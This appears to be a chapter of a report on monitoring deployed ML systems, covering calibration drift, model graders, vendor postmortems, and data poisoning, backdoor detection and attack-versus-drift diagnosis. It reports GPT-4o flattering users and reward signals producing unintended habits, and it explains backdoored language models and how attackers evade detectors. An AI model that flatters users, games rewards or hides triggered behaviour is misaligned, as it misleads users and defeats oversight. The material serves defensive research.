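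Confidence can also mislead when only the inputs have changed. Calibration on old data may not hold for unfamiliar data, and *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) warns that average confidence may then exceed real accuracy. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026), on monitoring safety classifiers, shows that the average of correctness scores is right if the scores are calibrated to current traffic, but drift makes that calibration worse. Keeping the scores calibrated requires recent labels, so these methods are best used between hand checks, each of which can also test the previous estimate.

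### When the grader is another model

A chatbot's answer to an open question has no single correct label, and reading thousands of answers takes too long, so many teams have a second language model grade them according to written rules. Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues call these graders autoraters and describe them as essential for work at this scale. They prefer a grader from a different model family and want people to check its grades against human judgment.

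Both precautions address known errors in model graders, which tend to favour longer answers and answers that resemble their own. When they compare two answers, they also tend to favour the one in a certain position. If a new version of a chatbot writes longer answers, its grades may rise even though the answers are no better.

Random grading errors are a different problem, because they make a real decline look smaller. If the grader accepts 95% of good answers and 30% of bad ones, the share it accepts is

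0.95 × p + 0.30 × (1 − p)

where p is the true share of good answers. When p falls from 92% to 88%, the accepted share falls only from 89.8% to 87.2%. Detecting that takes about 900 graded answers instead of 324, which is cheap for a machine. But the grader's own error rates must stay constant, so the team should keep using the same version of it.

People can correct a constant bias in an automated grader by grading a random subset of the answers themselves. Suppose the grader accepts 90% of 10,000 answers. People also grade 300 of those answers and accept 86%, while the grader accepts 90% of the same 300. The corrected estimate is 90% minus the 4-point difference, or 86%. If the grader and the people disagree on 8% of the 300, the margin of error is about 3.2 percentage points, compared with 3.9 for the human grades alone. The grader therefore saves a modest amount of human work, and it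 saves less as it gets worse.

An automated score can have a bias that nobody thought to check for. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how ChatGPT models began mentioning goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. OpenAI had used a reward signal in training to encourage a "Nerdy" personality that users could select. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI later audited, this signal tended to score answers with creature words higher than other answers to the same task. The models also began using such words outside that personality.

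OpenAI discovered its models' habit of mentioning goblins through user complaints and a researcher's observation rather than a drop in a test score. In November 2025, users complained that the model was too familiar, and a safety researcher who had seen a few goblin mentions asked to include the word in a check of verbal habits. Its use had risen 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. Some months later, after GPT-5.4, OpenAI divided the mentions by personality. The "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of answers but 66.7% of goblin mentions, a rate about 78 times that of all other answers. OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward that had encouraged the mentions and filtered the training data. GPT-5.5 had already started training by then, and the mentions returned in that model.

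### Faults that the developers' tests missed

OpenAI and Anthropic have also published accounts of more serious declines than the goblins, which did little harm. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) covers an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* covers faults in the servers that run its Claude models, and Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* covers changes to its programming tool.

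| Fault | Began | Main fix | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering GPT-4o update | April 24, 2025 | About April 29 | 5 |
| Claude requests sent to the wrong servers | August 5, 2025 | September 4 | 30 |
| Corrupted Claude output | August 25, 2025 | September 2 | 8 |
| Claude compiler fault | August 25, 2025 | September 4 to 12 | 10 to 18 |
| Less reasoning by default in Claude Code | March 4, 2026 | April 7 | 34 |
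| Claude Code discards earlier reasoning | March 26, 2026 | April 10 | 15 |
| Instruction to keep answers short | April 16, 2026 | April 20 | 4 |

These are the companies' own accounts, and they cover only declines that someone eventually noticed.

Before OpenAI released a model update that flattered users, the new model generally did well on the company's fixed tests, and a small share of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with and flattering the user, and decided that the good results outweighed the testers' doubts.

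The update used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an additional reward, and the user trial counted the same ratings. People sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them, and this bias both helped produce the flattery and made it look like an improvement in the trial. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account from April 2025, likewise attributes the problem to too much attention to short-term feedback.

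OpenAI detected the problem quickly after release. The rollout finished on a Friday, and by Sunday the company had concluded from early usage and user feedback that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began a full rollback on Monday, which took about a day. OpenAI then said it would add tests for sycophancy, let doubts about a model's behaviour block a release even when the metrics look good, and sometimes offer volunteers a trial phase.

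**Claude's server faults.** Anthropic took much longer to find its first fault, which sent some requests to servers set up for much longer inputs. At first, it affected only 0.8% of requests to the Sonnet 4 model. Users began to complain in early August, but Anthropic could not tell their complaints from the usual variation in feedback. By the time it opened an investigation in late August, two more faults had appeared. One occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, and the other sometimes made the system drop the most probable next word.

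Anthropic had been running benchmarks, safety tests and spot checks, and trying out changes on small groups first. It says its evaluations were too noisy and missed what users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong.

The first fault was hard to detect from average accuracy. Suppose Claude was normally right 92% of the time and every misrouted request produced a wrong answer, which is surely too pessimistic. Overall accuracy would fall by 0.7 percentage points, and by the sampling formula, a team would need to check about 8,600 answers to detect the drop. On August 29, a routine load-balancing change at Anthropic sent more requests to the wrong servers, and in the worst hour, on August 31, the fault affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. On the same assumptions, about 30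 checked answers from that hour would have been enough to detect the drop.

The fault was also spread unevenly, which the average over requests did not show. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message misrouted, and after one request went to a wrong server, that user's follow-ups were likely to go there too. A team is more likely to find such a fault if it groups its checks by server type or by user than if it draws a single sample from all traffic.

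User complaints alone are a poor way to detect a fall in performance. Willison notes in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality* that complaints about declining models often turn out to be unfounded. The complaints about Claude were right in this case, and Anthropic says users' specific examples helped it isolate the faults. Anthropic announced in its public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), on September 12 that it had identified the causes, 38 days after the first fault began.

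Anthropic said it would build more sensitive evaluations and run them continuously on its production systems. A test on a correctly configured server cannot reveal that customers' requests are going to other servers. Anthropic also added a check for unexpected characters and replaced the approximate method of choosing likely words with an exact one.

**Claude Code in 2026.** Half a year later, Anthropic again learned of a decline from its users. It began investigating complaints in early March, but at first neither its evaluations nor its staff's own use of the product reproduced the problems. The new faults were in the programming tool around the model, while the model and its servers worked normally.

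In the first change, Anthropic deliberately reduced the tool's default reasoning effort because long waits made the program seem frozen. Its tests had shown slightly lower intelligence and much shorter delays, which it considered a good trade. Users disagreed. Anthropic had measured the loss in intelligence but misjudged how much it mattered.

The second change was supposed to delete old reasoning once, when a user returned after an hour away. A bug deleted it again at every later step, which made Claude forgetful and repetitive. The bug passed code reviews and automated tests, and an unrelated change to the display hid it in most of the sessions that staff tried. It affected only sessions idle for more than an hour, so a test set of fresh sessions, of any size, would have missed it.

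The third change was an instruction to keep answers short. Several weeks of testing before the change had shown no decline. During the investigation, Anthropic removed the instructions one line at a time and ran a broader set of tests. One test showed a 3% drop, and the company withdrew the instruction.

Fortune (2026) reported that several customers had cancelled their subscriptions and that a senior AI executive at the chipmaker AMD had called the tool "unusable for complex engineering tasks". Anthropic has since promised to run a broad set of tests for each model whenever it changes Claude Code's standing instructions, and to gradually roll out any changes that might reduce quality. More of its staff will also use the same version as its customers.

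## How is poisoned training data found, and how much is missed?

A team can search for poison in the data before training, in the way a model responds to each example during training, or in the finished model. Hashes and provenance records don't replace these searches, because data can be false or harmful before anyone records a hash. In experiments, all three kinds of search have found poison. How much they miss depends mostly on how little poison the attacker needs and whether the attacker knows what the team checks for.

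### How little poison is enough

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiment on how many poisoned documents an attack needs. Researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). As is usual, they trained larger models on more text, so the largest had over 20 times as much as the smallest. Each training set included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to teach the model to write gibberish after a trigger phrase and behave normally otherwise.

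The researchers counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's output by more than 50. Perplexity measures how hard a text is to predict. If each token (a word or part of a word) had a 1 in 50 chance of coming next, the perplexity would be 50. With 250 poisoned documents, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 in models of every size, but with 100 the attack failed.

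Earlier studies assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%. For the 13-billion-parameter model, that would be about 155,000 documents of the length used in this attack. The attack succeeded with 250, or 0.00016% of the model's training text. A larger training set therefore gave no protection against this attack.

When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned finished models, meaning they trained them further on a smaller dataset, the number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 hardly changed the result. *SilentCall* (2026) reports the same pattern for AI agents fine-tuned to misuse their tools. In *Homeopathic Learning* (2026), adding clean examples of the same kind as the poisoned ones could even strengthen the poison's effect, but a model whose clean data consisted of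 general instructions almost never picked up the planted trait.

Anthropic limits the 250-document finding to simple backdoors with low-stakes behaviour, such as producing gibberish. The same number of documents may not be enough to teach a model to steal passwords.

### Why spot checks miss it

Suppose a training set has 100 million documents, 250 of them poisoned, and reviewers read 100,000 at random. Each poisoned document has a 0.1% chance of landing in the sample, so the chance that the reviewers meet at least one is

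1 − (1 − 0.001)^250 ≈ 22%

At one minute per document, the work takes about 1,700 hours. A better chance costs much more:

| Documents read | Chance of meeting at least one | Hours of reading |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 22% | 1,700 |
| 500,000 | 71% | 8,300 |
| 1,000,000 | 92% | 16,700 |
| 1,200,000 | 95% | 20,000 |

Twenty thousand hours is about ten years of full-time work for one person. Reviewers may also miss poisoned documents they read. If they recognise only half of them, the 22% falls to 12%. *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle*, a review of risks in health care, calls full screening by experts impractical and prohibitively expensive. Still, finding one poisoned document can help a lot, because a search for the same odd phrase may turn up the rest.

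Software therefore has to do most of the screening. A filter that caught 99% of poisoned documents and wrongly flagged 0.1% of clean ones would flag about 248 poisoned documents and 100,000 clean ones. A language model developer could delete them all without checking, since losing 0.1% of the web text would hardly affect the model. The pump operator can't delete flagged rows as freely, because they might include many of the few failures on record.

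An attacker can also compensate for an imperfect filter by planting more documents. Souly and colleagues' attack worked with 250 poisoned documents but failed with 100, so a filter that removed 60% of the 250 would probably have stopped it. If the attacker had planted 2,500, however, a filter that removed 90% would still have let 250 through.

### Checks on the data before training

The simplest check is outlier removal, in which the operator deletes any row with a reading more than, say, four standard deviations from its usual average. Like the range checks described earlier, this catches only crude poison. It may also delete readings from pumps that really were about to fail, which are the most important rows for training the model.

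For web text, developers use filters that reject pages with odd formatting, too much repetition or other signs of low quality. In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested such filters on the output of tools that opponents of AI use against companies that collect training data. One tool, Poison Fountain, gives web crawlers code with deliberate errors. The researchers found invented facts, misused functions or broken logic in 66.5% of its code samples. A public filtering procedure for code still accepted 93.6% of them, compared with 95.0% of ordinary code, because it examines the form of the code and these samples were well formed.

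The filters did better against a tool that traps crawlers in an endless maze of generated pages. They accepted only 16.4% of its text, but a trivial formatting change raised that to 91.9%.

Label-consistency checks look for rows whose label differs from those of similar rows. Suppose a row shows strong vibration and a rising temperature, but the pump is labeled as having stayed healthy. The operator finds the ten most similar rows. If the pumps in eight of them failed within a week, the label is worth checking. The operator can also train a model on four fifths of the data, apply it to the remaining fifth, and check the rows where it confidently predicts a different label.

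These checks are good at finding isolated labels that someone has switched. They can't find poisoned rows with correct labels, and they work poorly if the attacker adds a group of similar rows, since each row's label will then match its neighbours'. They also raise false alarms. If a pump fails without warning, its row has healthy-looking neighbours, so an operator who "corrects" every suspicious label would delete real failures from the record.

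### Screening medical claims against trusted knowledge

Some poisoned data has normal formatting and no wrong labels but makes false claims. To find it, a screen has to compare those claims with a trusted source. The best-known test of this idea is *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (Alber et al., 2025), from NYU Langone, a hospital system in New York. The team simulated an attack on The Pile, a large public collection of text for training language models. They attacked some medical concepts and kept others as controls, according to the paper's supplement.

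The review *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* summarises the results. When medical misinformation made up 0.001% of the training data, harmful answers to prompts designed to provoke them rose by 4.8%, but scores on standard language benchmarks did not change. A fixed test set can easily miss this damage because most of its questions are unrelated to the targeted concepts.

The team then built a screen from biomedical knowledge graphs, which are databases of known relationships such as which drug treats which disease. The software extracts the claims in a text and looks for each one in the graph. It would find a match for "metformin treats type 2 diabetes" but flag "metformin cures measles" because the graph has no such relationship. Alber and colleagues applied the screen to the models' answers instead of the training documents, though a developer could try the same check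 on documents.

The screen caught 91.9% of the harmful output and so missed about one harmful passage in twelve. Its F1 score was 85.7%. Together, the two figures imply that about 80% of the flagged passages were harmful:

precision = F1 × recall / (2 × recall − F1) = 0.857 × 0.919 / (1.838 − 0.857) ≈ 0.80

Precision depends heavily on how common harmful text is. Suppose half of the test passages were harmful. The screen must then have flagged about 23% of the harmless ones. At that rate, if only 1% of answers in daily use were harmful, roughly 96% of the alarms would be false. A hospital could accept that if an alarm only added a warning to the answer, but not if a doctor had to review each flagged answer.

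A knowledge graph also contains only what its editors have entered, so the screen may flag a true finding that is too recent to be in the graph. Pump operators can get trusted knowledge more easily from physics, as in the earlier check of flow readings against the motor.

### Loss and internal representations

During training, a team can watch the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts each example:

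loss = −ln(probability the model gave to the recorded answer)

The loss is 0.05 if the model gives the recorded label a 95% chance, and 3.0 if it gives the label a 5% chance. A row with a false label tends to have a high loss early in training, because the rest of the data contradict it. Later, a backdoor row may have an unusually low loss, because the model has learned to use the trigger as a shortcut to the answer. The team should therefore record the loss throughout training and look at both extremes. Sudden failures and repetitive rows will also have extreme losses.

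*BackFlush* (2026) describes two related checks for language models. ConfGuard looks for answers that the model gives with excessive confidence. POTS takes copies of the model saved during training, fine-tunes them on clean data and looks for unusual drift in their weights. POTS treats whatever was present at the start as normal, so it can miss poison from the early stages.

Two methods from 2018 search a neural network's internal representations, the lists of numbers it computes on the way from an input to an answer. The network has to recognise a trigger in order to respond to it, and this often leaves a trace in those numbers. Brandon Tran, Jerry Li and Aleksander Madry called the trace a spectral signature. Suppose the pump model is a neural network and its training data include 1,000 rows labelled "healthy", of which an attacker added 50 with a trigger pattern. The method has five steps:

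1. Train the network on all the data and record the representation r of each of the 1,000 rows.
2. Subtract the average representation r̄ from each one.
3. Find the direction v in which the results vary most.
4. Give each row the score ((r − r̄) · v)², its squared distance from the average in that direction.
5. Delete the rows with the highest scores and train the network again. The usual number to delete is 1.5 times the most poison the team expects, here 75 rows.

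Suppose the clean rows have an average of 0 and a variance of 1 in every direction, and the trigger moves the poisoned rows to an average of 6 in one direction. The variance there rises to 1 + 0.05 × 0.95 × 6², or about 2.7, so step 3 selects that direction. The overall average along it is 0.3, so a poisoned row scores about (6 − 0.3)², or 32, while a typical clean row scores about 1. Deleting the 75 highest-scoring rows removes nearly all the poisoned rows and about 25 clean ones.

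A group at IBM published activation clustering in the same year. The method compresses the same representations to a few dimensions, then splits each class's rows into two groups by similarity. In the example, the groups would probably contain about 950 and 50 rows, and the operator would inspect the 50. A small group isn't proof of poisoning, since standby pumps that rarely run might also form one.

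Both methods work only when a fair share of the data is poisoned. With one poisoned row in 1,000, the variance rises only to 1.04, which could easily be chance, and step 3 may pick the wrong direction. With 250 poisoned documents in 100 million, the variance would rise by less than 0.01%. Web pages also have no labels like "healthy" to divide them into classes, so neither method applies directly to the text a language model first learns from.

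An attacker can also train a model to hide the trace a backdoor leaves in its internal representations. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) tested detectors on language models with backdoors, including a model designed to evade detectors that read those representations. The paper's own method doesn't depend on patterns in the representations, and it perfectly separated inputs containing the trigger from normal inputs on that model.

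### Scanning a finished model

A company that downloads a model usually can't inspect the training data, so it can only test the model for a backdoor. This is difficult mainly because there are far too many possible triggers to try. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 3 × 10²² five-token phrases.

Microsoft's scanner shortens the search by making the model reveal its own training data. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, found that models with backdoors memorise poisoned examples more precisely than clean ones. The scanner works in four steps:

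1. Give the model only the formatting that normally comes before a user's message, and let it write. Repeat this with 510 different settings.
2. Find the strings that recur in the output. These are the candidate triggers.
3. Put each candidate in front of a few ordinary questions and score the model's reaction.
4. Test the ten best candidates on more questions, and flag the model if any of them changes its behaviour enough.

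The score in step 3 combines three signs of a trigger. The model gives the trigger little attention while processing the rest of the prompt, as though it were processing the two separately. Its answer also differs from the usual one and is more predictable. The scanner measures predictability by entropy, −Σ p ln p, which is lower when the answer is more predictable. If four next words are equally likely, the entropy is 1.39. If one has a 97% chance and the others 1% each, it is 0.17.

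The scanner doesn't have to recover the trigger exactly. In the smallest model tested, a single token from a trigger activated the backdoor about half the time.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 models with backdoors, ranging from 270 million to 14 billion parameters. It caught 36 of the 41 that produced a fixed sentence after the trigger, and five of the six that wrote insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but that is a small sample. Even if the true false alarm rate were 20%, the scanner would have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 13. A company that scans thousands of models would need a much larger test before it could trust a positive result.

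Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) lists further limits. The scanner needs the model's files, so it can't check a model that a company offers only through an online service. It works best on backdoors with a fixed output and may miss other types. The method assumes that the backdoor came from fine-tuning, so it may do worse on poison from pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of text.

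A later paper, *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026), tested the scanner's premise on a different backdoor, triggered by obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Of 512 texts that the model wrote without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor. The test used plain sampling rather than the full scanner, but it suggests that memorisation helps less when the trigger is a manner of speaking rather than a fixed phrase.

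*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger test, with about 800 backdoored models of up to 70 billion parameters. The researchers assumed that the defender has the model's weights and knows which bad behaviour to look for, but has neither the training data nor a clean copy of the model. Their most successful method tried some 24,000 random tokens and ranked them by how often each produced the behaviour. The true trigger, which the researchers had added to the list themselves, ranked first in 14 of 28 cases. A defender could test every single-token trigger by trying the whole vocabulary, but could not test every phrase. Three methods that searched for the trigger by mathematical optimisation never found it.

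The optimisation methods did find other strings that made the models misbehave. Such strings also exist in unpoisoned models, which makes false alarms hard to avoid. In one of Hughes and colleagues' models, 97% of random tokens changed the answer, so the true trigger's first-place ranking was uninformative. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research programme, describes the same problem in image models. Certain natural patches can affect clean models more than half the time, in the same way that a trigger affects a poisoned model.

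Triggers based on meaning, such as "the year is 2028", are even harder to find. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work backwards from a known bad behaviour to its trigger. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. *From Poisoned to Aware* instead trains a poisoned model to output its own trigger.

A detection method that works well can also fail once an attacker knows about it. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) introduces a method that reads a small model's weights without running the model. It identified part of the trigger in 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors, but succeeded on none of 16 models when an attacker adapted the training to avoid it. The adapted backdoors worked as well as the ordinary ones. A detection rate measured on attackers who don't try to evade the detector is therefore best treated as an upper limit.

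### Would the poison get in, and would it last?

One fair objection to the 250-document result is that Souly and colleagues put the poison into the training data themselves. A real attacker has to get it past crawlers and filters, and the developer's later training may then gradually remove its effect. Several studies have since tested both points.

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often text that outsiders add to web pages would reach a training set. They simulated this with comments on stored copies of pages, so they harmed no real site. About 3.4% of pages had a comment section. Text extraction preserved 71.9% of the added comments, and 5.5% of the pages with those comments passed the quality filters:

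0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.13%

At that rate, an attacker would have to try roughly 190,000 pages to get 250 documents through. The filters thus make poisoning much less efficient, but Graf and colleagues still consider it feasible with automation. Their estimate assumes the attacker can post on every page with a comment section, so moderators and spam filters would raise the number. Online advertisements also place outsiders' text on web pages, but they didn't work as a route for poisoning because crawlers don't save their text.

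The evidence on whether later training removes backdoors is mixed. Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean data slowly weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. The speed varied with how they had mixed in the poisoned data. They didn't test whether backdoors survive post-training, the stage that turns a raw model into an assistant.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, did test this, with a more dangerous behaviour. They trained models from scratch on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poisoned, and then turned them into agents that type commands on a computer, using only clean data. They counted the attack as successful on a prompt if the agent issued the attacker's command in at least one of 32 tries:

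| Parameters | Trigger that can occur in ordinary requests | Rare string as trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

The backdoor survived, especially in larger models. Ordinary tests did not reveal it. After pretraining, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on standard benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for the clean model.

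But this took poisoning 0.1% of the training data, or about 500,000 documents by the paper's figures. In a single training run with 2,500 poisoned documents and the rare string, the agent issued the command on 1.4% of prompts. Even 2,500 is ten times the number of documents that Souly and colleagues needed to make a model produce gibberish. The reply is therefore partly right, because a small amount of poison has so far had only a weak effect on an agent after normal training. An attack that works on 1.4% of prompts could still matter for an agent with millions of users.

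Graf and colleagues found the opposite trend with size. Their poison made models prefer one company to a competitor. After fine-tuning on clean data, a model with 65 million parameters kept about 40% of the effect, and one with 709 million kept less than 15%. The difference may come from the kind of behaviour the poison taught. Clean conversations can correct a general preference, but they rarely contain a trigger, so training on them does little to remove a model's response to one. All these models are far smaller than today's leading ones, so neither trend is a reliable guide to how those would respond.

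Hu and colleagues conclude that developers can't guarantee clean data, and that checking an agent's actions before they run is more practical. Such a check would stop any command it recognised as malicious, whatever the trigger was.

### Poison found outside the laboratory

The attacks described so far in this section took place in experiments, as did most of the work on supply chains (the models and datasets that companies take from others). For example, *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) presents research at Microsoft on how poisoned datasets and model files can make coding agents run malicious code. An older case, the poisoning of spam filters in the 2000s, happened in real use.

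Zhang and colleagues found more recent poison in real training data. They searched Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that many developers train on, for the output of anti-AI tools at three web addresses that Reddit users had disclosed. The archive held 564 distinct documents from those addresses. One page from a crawler trap called Nepenthes was also in FineWeb, a filtered dataset for training language models.

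Comparing the 564 documents with Souly and colleagues' 250 is misleading because the 250 all taught the same response to the same trigger, while the tools produce mazes of text and assorted errors, which the rest of the training data mostly contradict. Finding the pages in a dataset also doesn't show that any model behaves differently because of them.

Zhang and colleagues report that Nightshade, which alters images to mislead models trained on them, was downloaded 250,000 times within five days of its release. They also cite later research in which simple processing, such as enlarging the images, weakened this kind of protection. Of the anti-AI actions they identified in Reddit communities devoted to the dispute, 4.6% involved data poisoning.

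As with other silent failures, public cases probably understate how often poisoning happens, though nobody knows by how much.

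## When an alarm sounds, is it an attack or ordinary change, and what should the team do?

An alarm shows that the data or the model's performance has changed, but not why. The team needs to know the cause before it responds, because if someone has tampered with the recent data, retraining on it makes the problem worse.

### The slow-versus-abrupt rule

According to the NSA guidance of May 2025, gradual changes suggest drift, while abrupt and dramatic ones suggest an attack, because attackers often want a large effect quickly. The guidance gives no figures to support this.

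One of its own examples of drift contradicts the rule. If a data feed switches from miles to kilometres, every distance rises by 61% from one reading to the next without any attack. Another example, a company merger that changes who opens which files, can also take effect overnight.

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, hospitals went through an abrupt change that was not caused by an attack. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* tracked a model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Between three weeks before and three weeks after the first COVID-19 case, the share of patients who set off an alert each day rose from 9% to 21%. The number of alerts rose by 43% even though the hospitals had 35% fewer patients. A monitor of the model's outputs would have raised an alarm, and staff following the rule would have suspected an attack.

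The rule can also miss an attack. Korycki and Krawczyk (2020), in *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining*, warn that manipulated data can escape early detection and do damage over time.

How abrupt a change looks depends partly on how often the team measures. If a pump's temperature rises by 0.1 °C a day, daily checks show a gradual increase and monthly checks show a jump of 3 °C.

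### Most abrupt alarms are not attacks

Suppose that one alarm in 200 comes from an attack, and that abrupt change appears in 80% of attacks but only 20% of benign changes. The rule would then be a fairly good one. Even so, 10,000 alarms would divide like this:

| Alarm | Attacks | Benign changes | Share that are attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abrupt | 40 | 1,990 | 2.0% |
| Slow | 10 | 7,960 | 0.1% |
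| All | 50 | 9,950 | 0.5% |

An abrupt alarm is four times as likely as the average alarm to come from an attack, but 98% of abrupt alarms are benign because benign changes are much more common than attacks. If attacks caused one in 20 of all alarms, they would cause 17% of abrupt ones.

The share of alarms caused by attacks is hard to know, but experience at Google suggests that ordinary faults dominate. *How ML Breaks* (Papasian and Underwood, 2020) examined outages of one of the company's largest and oldest machine-learning pipelines. Most had little to do with machine learning and more to do with running a system across many computers. McGlohon (2021) lists the usual causes as badly checked releases, overloaded servers and unexpected interactions between systems. However, these were outages rather than drift alarms, and such counts cannot include attacks that went unnoticed.

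The rule is still useful for deciding which alarms to check. If an investigation costs €500 and an undetected attack costs €200,000, then by the earlier cost formula an investigation is worthwhile whenever the chance of an attack exceeds 0.25%. The chance is that high only for abrupt alarms. But an attacker who knows the rule can work slowly. If only 20% of attacks were abrupt, the same share as for benign changes, abruptness wouldn't help tell the two apart.

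### What can reveal the cause

Suppose a hot week raises the temperature readings of all 50 pumps by 4 °C. An intruder with access to the database could enter exactly the same numbers during a cool week. Any test that uses only the readings must give the same result in both cases, because its input is the same. Better statistics can't solve this problem, so the team needs evidence from outside the distribution:

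- **Provenance and access logs.** The team compares the time of the change with the times of software releases, sensor replacements and logins. If the readings jumped by exactly 61% a minute after an update to the gateway, the update is the obvious suspect. Logs are weaker evidence against an insider, whose access looks normal.
- **Independent sources.** A technician can measure a few pumps with a handheld thermometer, or the team can look up the weather. Two sensors that send their readings through the same gateway don't count as independent, because one intruder could alter both.
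- **Who gains.** If the false readings all make one supplier's pumps look healthy just before its warranty expires, the team should look harder for tampering. This is only a hint, since almost any change benefits somebody.
- **Replay on trusted data.** The team runs the current model on stored inputs whose hash still matches. If the predictions equal those on record, the model and its code are probably intact, and the cause lies in the live data or in the world. The team can also send recent raw readings through last month's version of the pipeline. If the alarm disappears, a software change probably caused it. A replay can't expose a backdoor whose trigger is missing from the stored inputs.

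Such evidence can outweigh a low base rate. Suppose the logs show an unexplained database change in 50% of attacks but only 0.5% of benign cases, so that it is 100 times as likely in an attack. An abrupt change is four times as likely in an attack. If the two clues are independent, the odds of an attack are

(1 / 199) × 4 × 100 ≈ 2

or two to one, which is a probability of about 67%. Neither clue would have been enough by itself.

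The people who use a system sometimes know things that its logs don't record. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes a hospital alert, which was not an AI model, for patients without the right isolation precautions. Alerts rose sharply in April 2023, with most of the overrides at one location. Dashboards showed the increase but not its cause, and technical staff found no logic errors or software changes. Interviews with non-technical staff revealed several causes. The increase came around the time the hospital stopped requiring everyone to wear masks.

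### Drift detectors that resist manipulation

Korycki and Krawczyk point out that ordinary drift detectors can't distinguish a genuine change from a planted one. *Online AutoML* (2026) illustrates this with a small experiment on network data from connected devices. The experiment used EDDM, which tracks the distance between a model's consecutive errors. For one model, EDDM raised 13 alarms without poisoning and 13 at each of two poisoning rates. In another run, where the attack added noise, one of 24 alarms coincided with a poisoned sample. No alarms coincided with one when the attack switched labels instead.

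Exact coincidence is a strict test, because a detector may need several errors before it reacts. EDDM may also be a poor choice, since *What Changed?* (Oda, 2026) found that it raised false alarms on unchanged data at every setting in the study. The experiment is therefore good evidence that an EDDM alarm doesn't prove poisoning, but weaker evidence about detectors in general.

Korycki and Krawczyk built a drift detector meant to ignore changes planted by an attacker. A small neural network learns to reconstruct normal rows of data, and the detector reports drift when the trend in the network's reconstruction errors changes. To protect the network's own training, the detector limits the influence of extreme rows and switches off inputs that look corrupted.

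The new detector was tested against five ordinary detectors on 12 data streams, six of them artificial. One test mislabeled 5% to 25% of the rows. The other inserted between 10 and 100 false patterns of 250 rows each, which are harder to resist because the rows in a pattern reinforce one another. The new detector ranked first on all 12 streams in both tests.

The size of the advantage is hard to judge because the paper defines its main score as the share of performance lost to the attack, so lower should be better, yet treats the highest scores as the best. The ranking is plausible, since the accuracy results also favour the new detector. But the researchers didn't design the attacks to defeat this detector. They also assumed that attacks usually make up a small part of the incoming data and come and go, while real drift persists, and a patient attacker could violate that assumption.

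There is also a limit that no detector can overcome. Suppose 10% of vibration readings normally exceed 3 mm/s, and an attacker controls 2% of all readings. By making all of those high, the attacker can raise the observed share to

0.98 × 10% + 2% = 11.8%

Now suppose the true share rises to 12%. The attacker can hold the observed share at 0.98 × 12%, or just under 11.8%, by making the same 2% of readings low. The team can't use this share to distinguish the two cases, however many readings it collects. A detector that resists this attacker has to ignore changes of about two percentage points, even real ones.

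Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Online change point detection under heavy-tailedness and contamination*, study this problem for changes in an average. They work out how the detection delay depends on the size of the change, when it happens and how much of the stream is corrupted. For a single column of data, they prove that no method can do much better than theirs.

Other research tries to protect the model instead of the detector. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (2025) calculates guarantees for models that learn from one new data point at a time while an attacker watches and adapts. Each guarantee holds only if the attacker chooses poisoned points from a set the defender has specified. For the pump operator, that set might be all readings within the permitted ranges.

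### The danger of automatic retraining

Korycki and Krawczyk describe a common way for systems to adapt to drift. When a detector issues a warning, the system starts storing recent rows and trains a new model on them in the background. If the change becomes large enough, the new model replaces the old one. An attacker who can set off the detector therefore also supplies the next model's training data.

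A broken pipeline can do the same damage without an attacker. A model retrained on the false zeros from the earlier example learns that zero flow is normal for a running pump. If the system also resets its baseline to include those zeros, the alarm stops, because the monitor now compares new false zeros with old ones.

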